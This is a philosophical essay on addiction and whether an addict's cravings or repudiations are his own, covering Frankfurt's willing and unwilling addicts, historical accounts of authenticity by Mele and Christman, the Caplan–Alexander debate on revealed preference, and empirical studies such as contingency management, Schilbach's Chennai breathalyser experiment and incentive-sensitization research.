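In the cases so far, a desire that a person repudiated was still their own despite the repudiation. Killmister describes people for whom being at odds with a desire is part of who they are, and calls this authentic alienation. The characters Woody Allen plays in his films know that their anxieties and desires are unjustified, but act on them partly because they are that kind of neurotic person. Some people similarly sabotage their own careers or love affairs. They don't think the urge is reasonable, but they see it as their own and treat it as a reason to act.

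Killmister therefore separates two questions that the idea of a second-order volition combines. The first is whether the person finds the desire reasonable, by whatever standard she applies to desires of that kind, and the second is whether she takes it to give her sufficient reason to act. The distinction yields one willing addict and three unwilling ones. One of the three is unwilling only in the sense that she finds her desire unreasonable, since she still takes it to give her sufficient reason to act.

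| Does she find her desire for the drug reasonable? | Does she take it to justify taking the drug? | What she might say |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "It's lovely, and I'm having some." |
| Yes | No | "It's lovely, but it will cost me my job." |
| No | No | "There's nothing in it, and I shouldn't touch it." |
| No | Yes | "It's an absurd thing to want, and that's me all over." |

Killmister thinks the third addict, whom she calls doubly unwilling, is less autonomous than either of the other two unwilling addicts, because nothing in the addict's own outlook supports what she does. The fourth addict has sincerely criticised her desire, but this doesn't show that the drug isn't part of what she values, because she has made her unreasonable craving into something like a personal style. It is harder to say whether she values the drug itself or only being the sort of person who takes it.

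### Repudiation as one fact among many

If no part of the mind speaks for the whole, an addict's rejection of his craving counts toward what he values but does not settle it. Suppose two men tell a counsellor that they want nothing more to do with the drug. The first has said so for years, is ashamed when he relapses, and has moved to another town to get away from his dealer. The second said it for the first time this morning, after a frightening night, and brightens whenever the conversation turns to the drug. On both Arpaly and Schroeder's theory and Sripada's, the first man's rejection counts for much more, because so much else in his mind fits with it.

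On this view, the first man's repudiation of his craving is both constitutive and evidential. It partly determines what he values, because it is one of the attitudes that make him who he is. It is also evidence of other such attitudes, like his love for his family. But other attitudes can outweigh it, and it can be misleading evidence of what they are.

The view gives much less guidance on how to weigh the facts together. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory involves both depth and conflict, and a craving can be both deep and in sharp conflict with the addict's other attitudes. In explaining responsibility, Sripada looks for any single care that supports an action. That method would give us a list of what the addict cares about, but not a way to decide between those cares when they compete. Sripada allows for rankings, but he also thinks that some people are torn between two rankings that are equally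 their own. For an addict like that, there would be no answer to which of his conflicting desires speaks for him, and someone who wanted to help him would have to decide what to do without one.

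## The view that the history of an attitude decides its authority

The theories so far mostly concern what is in a person's mind now. On Sripada's account, for example, it makes no difference whether someone came to care about a drug by trying it or because somebody brainwashed him. Other philosophers hold that an attitude has authority only if it arose in the right way, or at least not in certain wrong ways. On this view, the attitude of either of Frankfurt's main addicts could lack authority, since a drug or another person may have produced the willing addict's delight, and other people may have taught the unwilling addict his disgust.

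### Twins with different pasts

The usual argument for this view compares two people whose minds are exactly alike, whom Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls psychological twins. Suppose one willing addict came to love his drug over ten years, reflecting on it along the way. The other hated his craving until last night, when a neurologist hired by his dealer altered his brain while he slept. Both men now have the same craving, second-order volition and opinion of the drug. If only present attitudes count, the craving is as much the second man's own as the first's. Weimer thinks we want to call the craving the man's own only in the first case, and that the reason must lie in the men's pasts, since they differ in nothing else.

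The philosopher Alfred Mele has developed many cases in which manipulators change a person's values. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, discusses one in which they secretly turn a woman called Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, returns to people who, after working for years to become kind, wake up one day with a ruthless killer's values. He argues that such a person isn't responsible for what he does next if four conditions hold. First, for years his values ruled out even wanting to do it. Second, he was responsible for having those values. Third, manipulation he didn't consent to suddenly transformed them. Fourth, as a result, he either can't bring himself to do otherwise or could do so only by drawing on other values the manipulators gave him.

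Mele also gives a broader condition for when an attitude isn't authentically a person's own. According to Weimer, the attitude must have bypassed the person's capacities for controlling his mental life and so left him practically unable to shed it. The dealer's victim seems to meet this condition, because he had no chance to consider whether to become content.

Mele requires only that a person lack a certain kind of past, not that her attitudes have a good history. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to drop any of them immediately. If such a being is possible, Mele sees no reason why her values shouldn't be her own from the first moment. A defender of Frankfurt may ask why the dealer's victim can't own his attitudes if someone with no past could own the same ones. One answer is that the neurologist erased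 the victim's own values, while Athena lost nothing.

### Christman's test

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) leaves the judgement about an attitude's past to the person who has it. Under his conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous relative to a desire if he didn't resist its development when attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if he had attended. His lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman doubted that theorists could list the forbidden processes, because for any process on the list he could imagine someone who autonomously wanted her choices formed that way. For example, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to make her loathe cigarettes.

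However, a person can accept an attitude while objecting to how he acquired it, a difficulty that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* also notes. A man might be addicted because his cousin secretly laced his cigarettes. He would have resisted if he had known, but he now calls the addiction the best thing that ever happened to him. A woman might have been forced by her family into a clinic, where she fought the treatment every day. Three years later, she hates the drug and is grateful to her family. Under the 1991 conditions, neither his endorsement of the addiction nor her rejection of the drug is autonomous.

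In the later *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks instead whether the person would disavow the attitude itself on learning how it arose. His example is a woman devoted to a revolutionary cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on discovering this, her autonomy is in question. But someone may think his upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how he turned out. On this version, the grateful woman's repudiation is her own, which seems right. The endorsement of the cousin's victim is also his own, if he would stand by it.

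Weimer objects that a person can only answer Christman's question with the mind he has now. A competent neurologist would implant a contentment that survives the news of its origin, and his victim would say he is glad somebody did it. Christman saw this danger in his 1991 article, which criticises a similar proposal by Robert Young because strong enough conditioning could survive the discovery of its source. Christman's later version therefore excludes reflection under influences that guarantee its result, such as torture, drugs that prevent settled concentration, or an education that severely limits a person's chances to ask questions. This handles the neurologist case, but it also brings back something like the list of forbidden processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that theories that simply stipulate such influences don't explain why these ones, and not others, threaten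 self-government.

Christman's later test also depends on how strongly a person must reject an attitude before it stops being his own. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, finds that Christman moves between ordinary alienation and a deep kind that leaves someone unable to present even a minimally settled self to others. If only deep alienation counts, an unwilling addict who goes to work, pays his rent and clearly explains why he hates his craving might count as autonomous with respect to that craving. If every kind counts, the test becomes as demanding as requiring wholehearted endorsement, which Christman wanted to avoid.

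### Frankfurt's two switches

In footnote 10 of his 1971 paper, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made an addict. He says that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people, unaware of each other, who flick two switches at the same moment when either switch would have turned on the light. Each is fully responsible for the light's going on, not half responsible.

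In the footnote, Frankfurt says that the other man caused the addiction, but not that he caused the addict's delight in it, which is what makes the addict willing. In the two-switch comparison, that delight corresponds to the addict's own switch. If the other man implanted the delight as well, he worked both switches, and the comparison no longer shows that the addict is responsible.

Frankfurt later took an uncompromising position on implanted attitudes. In passages that Mele quotes, he says that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, it "does not matter how he got that way" as far as responsibility is concerned. His only other requirement is that the person's attitudes be fairly well integrated with the rest of his mind. This lets Frankfurt reject some implants without looking at their history. If the dealer's victim wakes up content but still cries when his daughter telephones,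 his contentment may not yet be his own. But Beth's new values are as well integrated as Manson's, and Christman observes in his 1991 notes that an entire life can be coherently manipulated.

Talbert agrees with Frankfurt but gives a different argument. He says that when we blame someone, we respond to how she weighs our interests against her desires. If Beth injures a person out of malice, her ill will toward that person is real, whoever gave it to her. Historicists, as Talbert calls his opponents, may reply that the malice isn't properly hers.

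Talbert's argument is more convincing about what Beth values than about whether to blame her. She now enjoys cruelty and sees reason to pursue it, so it would be odd to say that she doesn't value it, however horrible the explanation is. The dealer's victim likewise values his drug this morning. His history matters more to how other people should respond than to whether he values the drug. An old friend has a good reason to get the neurologist's work undone, since yesterday the man wanted above all to be rid of his craving and he never reconsidered.

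### Contentment that the drug produced

Real drugs can change a person's outlook without a neurologist's intervention. If heroin made the willing addict content with heroin, it bypassed his reasoning in one respect, since it changed his attitude without any argument. But bypassing someone's reasoning in this way can't be enough to disqualify an attitude. A severely depressed woman may take medicine and begin to care about her garden again, without any argument for gardening. We would probably explain the difference by saying that she took the medicine in order to care about things again, whereas few people take heroin in order to become contented addicts.

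Consent at the start isn't enough either. Weimer recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later judges the experiment too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving. It arose autonomously, yet Mele denies that she keeps it autonomously. He once proposed that a person autonomously keeps a desire only if he can shed it or doesn't rationally judge it best to do so. On this condition, Alice's present rejection of the craving matters even though she acquired it autonomously, while the willing addict's craving may still be his own because he has no wish to shed it. If the drug has shaped his judgement about that, the result depends heavily on what counts as judging rationally.

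Christman's later test adds little here, because an addict usually knows how he came to love the drug. If we tell him that heroin made him content with heroin, he may reply that he takes it for that effect. His answer has authority only if the drug isn't distorting his reflection, and Christman's example of distortion is a drug that prevents settled concentration. Someone who takes a steady dose and can concentrate well would pass the test, even if the drug had thoroughly changed what he cares about.

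### An instilled repudiation

Suppose the willing addict's family, rather than his dealer, sends the neurologist, and he wakes up loathing the drug he loved the day before. By Frankfurt's standard he has become an unwilling addict, and his craving is now a force other than his own. By Mele's standard the new loathing isn't authentically his if he can't get rid of it. Weimer's *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* (2014) supports Mele's verdict, holding that removing a handicap undermines a person's autonomy if he had reflectively decided to keep it. Yet many people who would want the dealer's neurologist to reverse his work would happily leave this neurologist's work alone because they disapprove of heroin, even though both neurologists did the same thing.

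A person's upbringing can also lead him to repudiate a desire. Suppose that the man in Watson's example who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work is attracted only to men, and that from the age of six his parents and their congregation taught him that such attraction is evil. At thirty he prays for it to stop, avoids men he likes, and moves to another town after falling in love. He meets every condition for being an unwilling addict under the theories discussed so far. He wants his desire not to move him, judges it worthless, and has a firm policy of giving it no weight. Watson notes that someone so anxious may get no pleasure from giving in, so the man's misery afterwards would be poor evidence that he doesn't value love with a man.

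His upbringing may also distort what he thinks he feels. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who is married and in love with his cousin Sue. Jude breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of her leaving, but because of his Christian upbringing he mistakes his feeling for a friend's concern. The man in the congregation might likewise describe the love of his life as a temptation he happened to meet at work.

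Most of Mele's conditions don't fit this man. Nobody erased his earlier values, because at six he had hardly any. Weimer's 2014 article mentions Robert Noggle's view that manipulation is compatible with autonomy if it forms a person's first stable self, but not if it implants something into an existing one. On that view the man's repudiation is his own. Weimer sides with Mikhail Valdman, who objects that nothing important can depend on which desires and commitments "happened to get there first". If we say that the congregation bypassed the child's capacity, however modest, to control his mental life, we have to say the same of most early moral teaching.

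Christman's test handles this case better. The man might disavow his disgust, as some people have, if he saw that it came from adults who frightened him as a child. If he instead thanked God that they reached him early, we could ask whether his education ever allowed him to question what he learned. We must apply the test to his disgust before we apply it to his attraction to men. If we started with the attraction, we would find that he is alienated from it and conclude that it isn't his own, but that conclusion would rely on the disgust, whose history is in doubt.

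If the unwilling addict looks back in the same way, he may find that his loathing began when he lost his job and a friend died of an overdose. He would probably stand by it, because these events are also his reasons for loathing the drug. The disgust of the man in the congregation came from fear of the devil, which is a reason to reject his desires only if the teaching is true. This seems to be the most important difference between them, but it isn't purely historical, because to see it we have to judge that heroin has harmed the addict and that loving men isn't evil. Someone who accepted the congregation's teaching would think both men had equally good reason to repudiate their desires. An addict who learned his disgust in a teetotal home and has never been harmed by the drug is in some ways closer to the man in the congregation than to other unwilling addicts.

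### Consenting to a heroin prescription

Some doctors prescribe heroin to severely addicted patients, usually after other treatments have failed. In *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), the philosopher Louis Charland doubted that such patients are competent to consent to trials of this treatment. He argued that addiction involves a compulsion to take the drug, and may also alter the values by which a patient judges the offer. The second worry concerns the history of her preference for heroin. If the drug produced that preference, her agreement may be just another of its effects.

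In *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006), Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu reply that people are likely to be sober when they approach researchers. They also argue that an outside force makes a choice non-autonomous only if it is irresistible, and they deny that heroin is. They regard desires for drugs as strong but ordinary appetites. In their view, an addict's wish to do something harmful doesn't show that she is irrational, so anyone who wants to keep heroin from her should argue from harm, not from a lack of free will.

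Neil Levy agrees that addicts can choose, but he thinks that addiction still impairs their autonomy. In *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006), he argues that autonomy requires a person to integrate her life over time and pursue a single conception of the good, and that addiction prevents this. In a reply to Foddy and Savulescu, he also appealed to ego depletion, the theory that resisting temptation uses up self-control. A replication in 23 laboratories, published in 2016, found almost no such effect, but his argument about integrating a life over time doesn't depend on it. That argument also doesn't count against every decision an addict makes. A patient who agrees on a calm morning to take a supervised dose each day, so that she no longer has to find money for heroin, is making the sort of plan that her addiction usually defeats.

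An unwilling addict can agree to take prescribed heroin without approving of her craving. She might accept it because she wants to stop stealing and to know what is in the syringe. She may well have had those aims before she became addicted. Charland's worry about altered values applies only to the extent that her decision depends on a preference that heroin gave her.

If we distrust her agreement to take heroin, we should examine her agreement to detoxify as carefully, since she may be ashamed, in withdrawal, or afraid of a judge. If a doctor considers her competent only when she turns heroin down, he is using her answer to decide whether she was fit to give it. Quante recommends a default-and-challenge structure for autonomy, in which we treat a person as autonomous unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The doctor would then need the same kind of reason to set aside either answer.

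### Endorsements and repudiations under the same tests

The table applies the three tests to endorsements and repudiations, using Frankfurt's later condition, Mele's broader condition and Christman's later condition. It also includes the case of a man whose congregation taught him to abhor cruelty.

| Attitude | Frankfurt: is he wholeheartedly behind it, and is it well integrated? | Mele: did it bypass his control, and is he unable to shed it? | Christman: would he keep it on learning its history, reflecting without distortion? |
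|---|---|---|---|
| Delight in a drug, implanted overnight | His own, if integrated | Not his own | Not his own, if the implant fixes his answer |
| Loathing of a drug, implanted overnight | His own, if integrated | Not his own | Not his own, if the implant fixes his answer |
| Delight that grew over years of use | His own | Unclear, since the drug affected him directly but he may have had chances to stop | His own, if he stands by it with a clear head |
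| Loathing that grew out of years of harm | His own | His own | Probably his own |
| Disgust at his sexual orientation, taught in childhood | His own | Unclear, since a small child has little control to bypass | Depends on whether he could ever question it |
| Horror of cruelty, taught in childhood | His own | Unclear, for the same reason | Depends on whether he could ever question it |

Mele's and Christman's tests treat the two neurologists alike, since they rule out the implanted loathing on the same grounds as the implanted delight. Mele's test has more trouble distinguishing a willing addict whose drug slowly changed his outlook from one who thought carefully about it throughout, since both might have the same drug history and differ only in how much they thought about it.

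None of the tests separates the last two attitudes by their history. The man may have learned both from the same people, in the same years and with the same threats of hell, but few of us would discount his horror of cruelty for that reason. Christman's test could separate them if the man would keep one and give up the other after reflecting freely. He would then need a reason to treat them differently, and since their histories are the same, that reason would have to come from what he thinks of cruelty and of loving men.

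## The view that choices show what addicts value

The theories discussed so far all take the unwilling addict's complaint seriously, even if they don't treat it as decisive. A sceptic may doubt that the complaint is good evidence of what he wants. We usually find out what people want by watching what they choose, and this man chooses the drug every time. According to the sceptic, the addict wants the drug more than he wants to abstain, and his talk of being overpowered is mostly a polite way of saying so.

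The best-known source of this view is the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who argued for over forty years that calling someone mentally ill is a moral judgement, not a medical one. In *The Ethics of Addiction*, published the same year as Frankfurt's paper, he applied this to drugs and claimed a fundamental right of self-medication. He wanted to explain the behaviour of mentally ill people by their motives, as we explain everyone else's, on the principle that what people do is better evidence of their motives than what they say.

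### Preferences, constraints and a gun

In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan turns Szasz's view into an argument about consumer choice. Economists explain what people do by what they are able to do (their constraints) and what they want (their preferences). Caplan says that physical illness tightens a person's constraints. Someone with flu, for example, can't walk as fast or as far as usual. Heavy drinking doesn't seem to work like this. Psychiatrists diagnose alcohol abuse by looking for such things as neglected work, drunk driving, arrests and family quarrels, and Caplan takes each as a sign of how much the drinker will give up for alcohol. He concludes that alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods.

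Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for doubtful cases. If we can change what someone does just by changing his incentives, he was able to act differently but preferred not to. Pointing a gun at a paralysed man won't make him walk, but it will probably stop an alcoholic from drinking.

Defenders of this view must also explain why addicts express regret. Caplan observes that few alcoholics will admit their priorities, and that expressing regret is an excellent way to avoid punishment and disapproval. In a post for Econlib (2018), he compares "I can't stop drinking" with "I can't come to your party", which usually means that the speaker would rather do something else.

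There is a serious argument for this view. A drinker gives up money, health and his family's goodwill to drink, but loses nothing by saying that he wishes he didn't want alcohol. If he has to face a wife, an employer or a magistrate, he has a reason to say this whether or not it is true. His saying it is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

### The man who goes back to his meetings

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) thinks that this view can't explain how alcoholics behave over time. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, he imagines a drinker who stops drinking and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After one very bad day he gets drunk, is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself, survives, and returns to his meetings. If he is only pretending to want sobriety, he has kept up an enormous pretence to excuse one evening that most people would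 have forgiven anyway. Alexander adds that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients choose to go.

Caplan replied five years later in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*. He says that "I have a disease" is such a convenient excuse that heavy drinkers use it without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. He also points out that remorse is not a sign of illness. Judas betrayed Jesus, felt guilty and hanged himself, but we don't conclude that he was sick.

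The comparison with Judas may help Caplan on the question of illness, but it weakens the claim that regret is only talk, since nobody thinks Judas was faking his regret. Alexander's drinker is also hard to understand unless he really objects to his drinking. Caplan can still say that this drinker is atypical, and he argued in 2006 that the people most likely to be diagnosed with severe substance abuse are heavy users with no wish to change. Neither writer says how many drinkers are of each kind.

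### What the gun shows

Alexander's other main objection is to Caplan's gun test. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), he describes having shingles without a visible rash, which made him itch so badly that he couldn't stop scratching in public. If somebody had threatened to shoot him for scratching, he would have sat on his hands, so by Caplan's test he had simply acquired a preference for scratching. Yet he didn't enjoy it or think it sensible, and he wanted the itch to go away.

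Alexander explains both the scratching and the effect of the gun with a simple model, loosely based on research into how lampreys select actions. Each possible action has a strength, and the strongest wins. In his example, a man's wish to stay sober for his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200, so he drinks. A drug called naltrexone reduces the urge to 180. New friends at Alcoholics Anonymous, a warning from his boss, a $20,000 deposit that he will lose if he drinks, and a book on self-control each add 20 in favor of sobriety, and therapy adds 10, so sobriety now wins by 190 to 180. A few months later a friend dies, which adds 20 to the urge, and he stops going to his meetings, which takes 20 away from sobriety, so he drinks again.

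The numbers are invented, but they show why the gun test can't settle what the man values. A gun gives him a very strong reason to resist, so his resisting shows only that his urge was weaker than his fear of death, not how he regards the urge when nobody is threatening him.

In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander also argues that there is no sharp line between "couldn't" and "preferred not to". He imagines a demon who controls the nerves in his legs with a dimmer switch. At 25% he can shuffle along in agony if the demon threatens to kill him, and at 24% he can't move. Caplan would have to say that Alexander merely prefers not to walk at the first setting and is disabled at the second. In his earlier reply, Caplan had allowed some grey areas, but he thought them marginal and held that a person who does something either wanted to do it or had to.

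Much of this dispute is about whether addiction is an illness, which we can leave open. On what addicts value, Caplan and Frankfurt disagree less about the facts than one might expect. Frankfurt also says that the unwilling addict's will is his desire for the drug. They disagree about whether the desire he acts on counts as his preference.

### Pressing the button

Caplan later accepted that many of the regrets are sincere. In a post on depression for Econlib, he bets that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. But he calls this a meta-preference, a preference about one's preferences, and denies that it changes what they prefer. Some people have a gene that makes coriander taste horrible. They didn't choose the gene and might like to be rid of it, but they still prefer not to eat coriander. Caplan adds that almost everybody would like to be less lazy or more patient,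 but "you still are the preferences you really have."

His case now rests on the philosophical claim that only the preferences we act on count, rather than on doubts about what drinkers say. Alexander disagrees. He calls a preference a goal if the person wants to have it and an urge if the person would rather not, and he thinks a good society helps people to pursue their goals. This is close to Frankfurt's distinction and has similar problems. Alexander admits that a gay person in a strict religious community may count his attraction as an urge, and that a person of normal weight who wants to be as thin as a model may count ordinary hunger as an urge.

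Caplan had pressed him on the first of these cases, saying that many gay teenagers even today would take a pill to change their orientation. The example is a good reason not to infer that something is worthless to a person because he wishes he didn't desire it. But it doesn't support the view that his actions show what he values, since some of those teenagers act on their attraction and others never do.

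### Paying people not to use drugs

Caplan supports his view with evidence that addicts respond to much smaller incentives than a gun. He cites studies in which drug use fell as prices rose, and a 1999 article on contingency management, in which a clinic rewards patients for passing drug tests. In a common version, a patient gives urine samples several times a week and receives a voucher for each clean one. The vouchers rise in value with each consecutive clean sample and drop back to their starting value after a failure.

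Later trials support his view. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 74 reports covering 10,444 adults. Patients who could earn rewards did better by the end of treatment on all six outcomes examined. The gap was 0.70 standard deviations for stimulants such as cocaine and 0.58 for illicit opioids. If results follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.70 means the average patient with rewards did better than about three-quarters of those without them.

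The benefit shrinks when the rewards stop, but some of it seems to last. *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment* (Ginley et al., 2021) pooled 23 trials. At follow-up, typically about six months after the last reward, the odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high for patients who had earned rewards as for patients who had received other treatments.

These results make it hard to believe that most cravings are irresistible in the way Frankfurt stipulates. Unwilling addicts can still exist, because an addict's unwillingness depends on his attitude to the craving, not on its strength. Someone can wish she would stop giving in to a craving she could resist, as Greenspan did when she smoked.

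The results are also a problem for the view that people's choices directly show what they value. On that view, a father who stays clean for a voucher worth a few dollars, after years of failing to stay clean for his children, values the voucher more than his children, which is absurd. Caplan could reply that any one dose does the children very little extra harm, so the father never had to choose between them and the drug. That is reasonable, but it means that each choice shows only how he regards one dose on one day. It doesn't show whether he rejects a life of taking the drug, as the unwilling addict says he does.

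### Paying for sobriety in Chennai

If regret is suspect because expressing it costs nothing, we can test it by seeing whether people will risk money on changing. Caplan himself suggests a test of this kind when he discusses stickK, a website where users stake money on keeping their resolutions. He remarks that if people really were divided into competing selves, stickK would be a technology giant and not a "rounding error".

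The economist Frank Schilbach ran a more direct test in 2014 with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India (Schilbach 2019, *Alcohol and Self-Control*). The men were between 25 and 60 and reported drinking roughly three to nine standard drinks a day. For about three weeks they visited a study office each evening and took a breathalyser test. One group received 90 rupees a visit whether or not they had been drinking. Another received 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if they were sober. Most of the men earned about 300 rupees a day, so this was a strong incentive.

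The third group tried the sobriety incentive for three days. For each of the next two weeks, they then chose between keeping it and taking a fixed payment. Schilbach had them make this choice for three different payment amounts, then picked one of their choices at random to put into effect. On the last day he gave every driver the same three choices.

| Fixed payment per visit | Cost of choosing the incentive, on a sober day | Cost of choosing the incentive, on a drinking day |
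|---|---|---|
| 90 rupees | None: he gains 30 | 30 rupees |
| 120 rupees | Nothing | 60 rupees |
| 150 rupees | 30 rupees | 90 rupees |

A man who expects to be sober anyway might choose the incentive over 90 rupees just to earn more. That reason doesn't apply to the other two choices, where the incentive can never pay more than the fixed sum. Even so, more than half of the men chose it over 120 rupees, and more than a third chose it over 150. Those who turned down 150 rupees gave up a tenth of a day's income on each visit even if they never drank beforehand, and a fifth if they expected to be sober half the time.

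According to the best-known economic theory of rational addiction, by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, nobody would do this. Their addict plans his drinking in advance and carries out the plan, so he has no use for a penalty on his own future behaviour. The drivers seem to have expected to drink when the time came, and they paid to make it less likely, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

One reason for caution is that Schilbach put the 90-rupee choice into effect nine times out of ten. The men knew only that each choice had some chance of counting, but a man who guessed the odds would have risked little by turning down 150 rupees. Some may also have wanted to impress the surveyors, although that would have cost them a tenth of a day's income. Schilbach also excluded the heaviest drinkers because sudden withdrawal can kill, so the results may not hold for people with the most severe addictions.

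The incentives raised the share of sober visits by 13 percentage points, or about a third, but total drinking hardly changed because the men mostly drank later in the evening instead. So their willingness to pay for sobriety may not mean they rejected drinking altogether. A man who pays to be sober at seven o'clock may object to drinking at work, or to going home drunk with his wages in his pocket, but not to drinking at ten.

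The men who received sobriety incentives also saved over 50% more at the study office than the men on fixed payments, although their earnings and spending on alcohol had barely changed. Schilbach attributes this to alcohol making people give less weight to the future. A savings account that the men couldn't withdraw from also raised savings, but not for men who already had the sobriety incentive. If he is right, a driver's choices about money depended partly on whether he was sober when he made them, so anyone inferring his values from his choices has to decide which choices to count.

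Schilbach notes that people elsewhere have rarely paid much to bind themselves. In one study of tedious tasks, over half of the participants were willing to restrict their future options when it was free, but only 9% would pay 25 cents for it. This gives some support to Caplan's remark about stickK. But people who won't pay to restrict themselves may simply overestimate their willpower, and the drivers had good reason not to overestimate theirs.

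### Limits on phones and medicines for craving

*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports a similar test on smartphones. The researchers recruited about 2,000 Android users in the United States and let a random group of them set daily time limits on their own apps. Most set limits that restricted their use, though nobody paid them to. Over twelve weeks, the group used social media and similar apps for 22 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 16%. Participants who were paid to cut down for three weeks used these apps for 56 minutes a day less during that time and 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks afterwards. From a model fitted to these results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Unlike the demand for limits, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions. But because setting a limit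 is free, it is weaker evidence of sincerity than the drivers' choices.

Medicines come closer to the button that Caplan imagines. Naltrexone, for example, blocks the effects of opioids and reduces the urge to drink. Han, Jones, Einstein and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Medications for Alcohol Use Disorder in the US*, found that only 1.6% of American adults with alcohol use disorder used a medicine for it in 2019. This doesn't show that the other 98% are content with their craving, because many drinkers have never heard of these medicines, many doctors don't offer them, and they weaken the urge without removing it.

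People who do seek such medicines provide better evidence. In *Comparative Effectiveness of Extended-Release Naltrexone versus Buprenorphine-Naloxone for Opioid Relapse Prevention*, Lee, Nunes, Novo and colleagues (2018) compared two of them in 570 opioid users who had entered inpatient treatment. One was buprenorphine, which relieves craving but is itself an opioid. The other was an injection of naltrexone, which blocks nearly all of heroin's effects for a month and which patients can have only after going through withdrawal. In the buprenorphine group, 94% started the medicine, compared with 72% in the naltrexone group. Within 24 weeks, 57% of those assigned to buprenorphine and 65% of those assigned to naltrexone had relapsed.

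Taking buprenorphine is an ambiguous sign of what an addict values, because a willing addict who has run out of money might want it too. He would have little reason to want a naltrexone injection. The 204 people who started naltrexone went through withdrawal and then gave up the effects of heroin for weeks, and it is hard to believe they did so only to please others. Many relapsed, but this doesn't show they were insincere when they started.

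Evidence that a medicine works shows much less about what people want. Hendershot, Bremmer, Paladino and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave a weight-loss drug or a placebo to 48 drinkers, and the drug reduced their craving. But they recruited people who weren't seeking treatment, so the participants hadn't asked to be rid of the craving.

### Sincere and still in conflict

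The drivers and the naltrexone patients show that some addicts really are unwilling, because they object to their craving enough to pay for help against it. Paying is an action, so anyone who trusts actions over words should accept this evidence.

But the same people also spend money on their craving. In a separate survey, Schilbach asked men in ten low-paid occupations in Chennai how much they spent on alcohol. Average spending by occupation ranged from 9% to 43% of daily income. If we judged what such a man valued by how much he would pay for it, we would usually conclude that he valued alcohol more than sobriety. Someone who agrees with Caplan would count this spending, but someone who thinks the craving is alien to the man would not. More data about what people pay can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about which payments to count.

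Costly choices don't show why someone rejects a desire, either. Suppose the man whose congregation taught him that his attraction to men is evil spends his savings on a treatment that promises to remove it. His payment proves his sincerity as well as any rickshaw driver's does, but it gives us no more reason to think that love with a man would be worthless to him.

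## Whether real addicts hold settled attitudes to their cravings

Frankfurt could stipulate how his three addicts felt about their cravings, but with real addicts we have to find out. His theory and Watson's fit real addicts only if a person can crave something without liking it or thinking it worthwhile. An addict's rejection of his craving also has to last if it is to matter much, and it would be a problem if it vanished whenever he took the drug. Philosophers who reason from the willing and the unwilling addict tend to assume that most addicts resemble one or the other. Researchers know a good deal about craving and liking, less about how an addict's attitudes change from hour to hour, and very little about how many addicts are of either type.

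### Wanting without liking

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers thought that people first took drugs for pleasure and later kept taking them to avoid withdrawal. This doesn't explain why people become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal, or why someone relapses a year after detoxification. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addiction increases how much people want a drug without increasing how much they like it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, trace the theory to three findings:

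- Repeated, intermittent use of a drug can make the brain's dopamine system react more and more strongly to it, though people differ greatly in how susceptible they are.
- The change can last for months or years after the person stops.
- Dopamine makes us want things but doesn't make us enjoy them more.

A susceptible person who keeps using a drug will therefore have stronger and stronger urges when something reminds him of it, such as an old friend or a particular street, even if he enjoys the drug less than he used to.

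Researchers measure liking in rats by their facial reactions and wanting by whether they work for a reward. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats never voluntarily ate, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths.

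Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, describe an experiment by Cindy Wyvell that increased wanting instead. She trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, on other days, to associate a sound with free sugar. She then injected tiny amounts of amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the brains of some of them. These rats didn't seem to like sugar any more than the others, and they pressed the lever no more often while the sound was off. When they heard the sound, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more often than undrugged rats that also heard it. They slowed down again when it stopped. If the amphetamine had made them expect more pleasure from the sugar, they should have pressed more in silence too.

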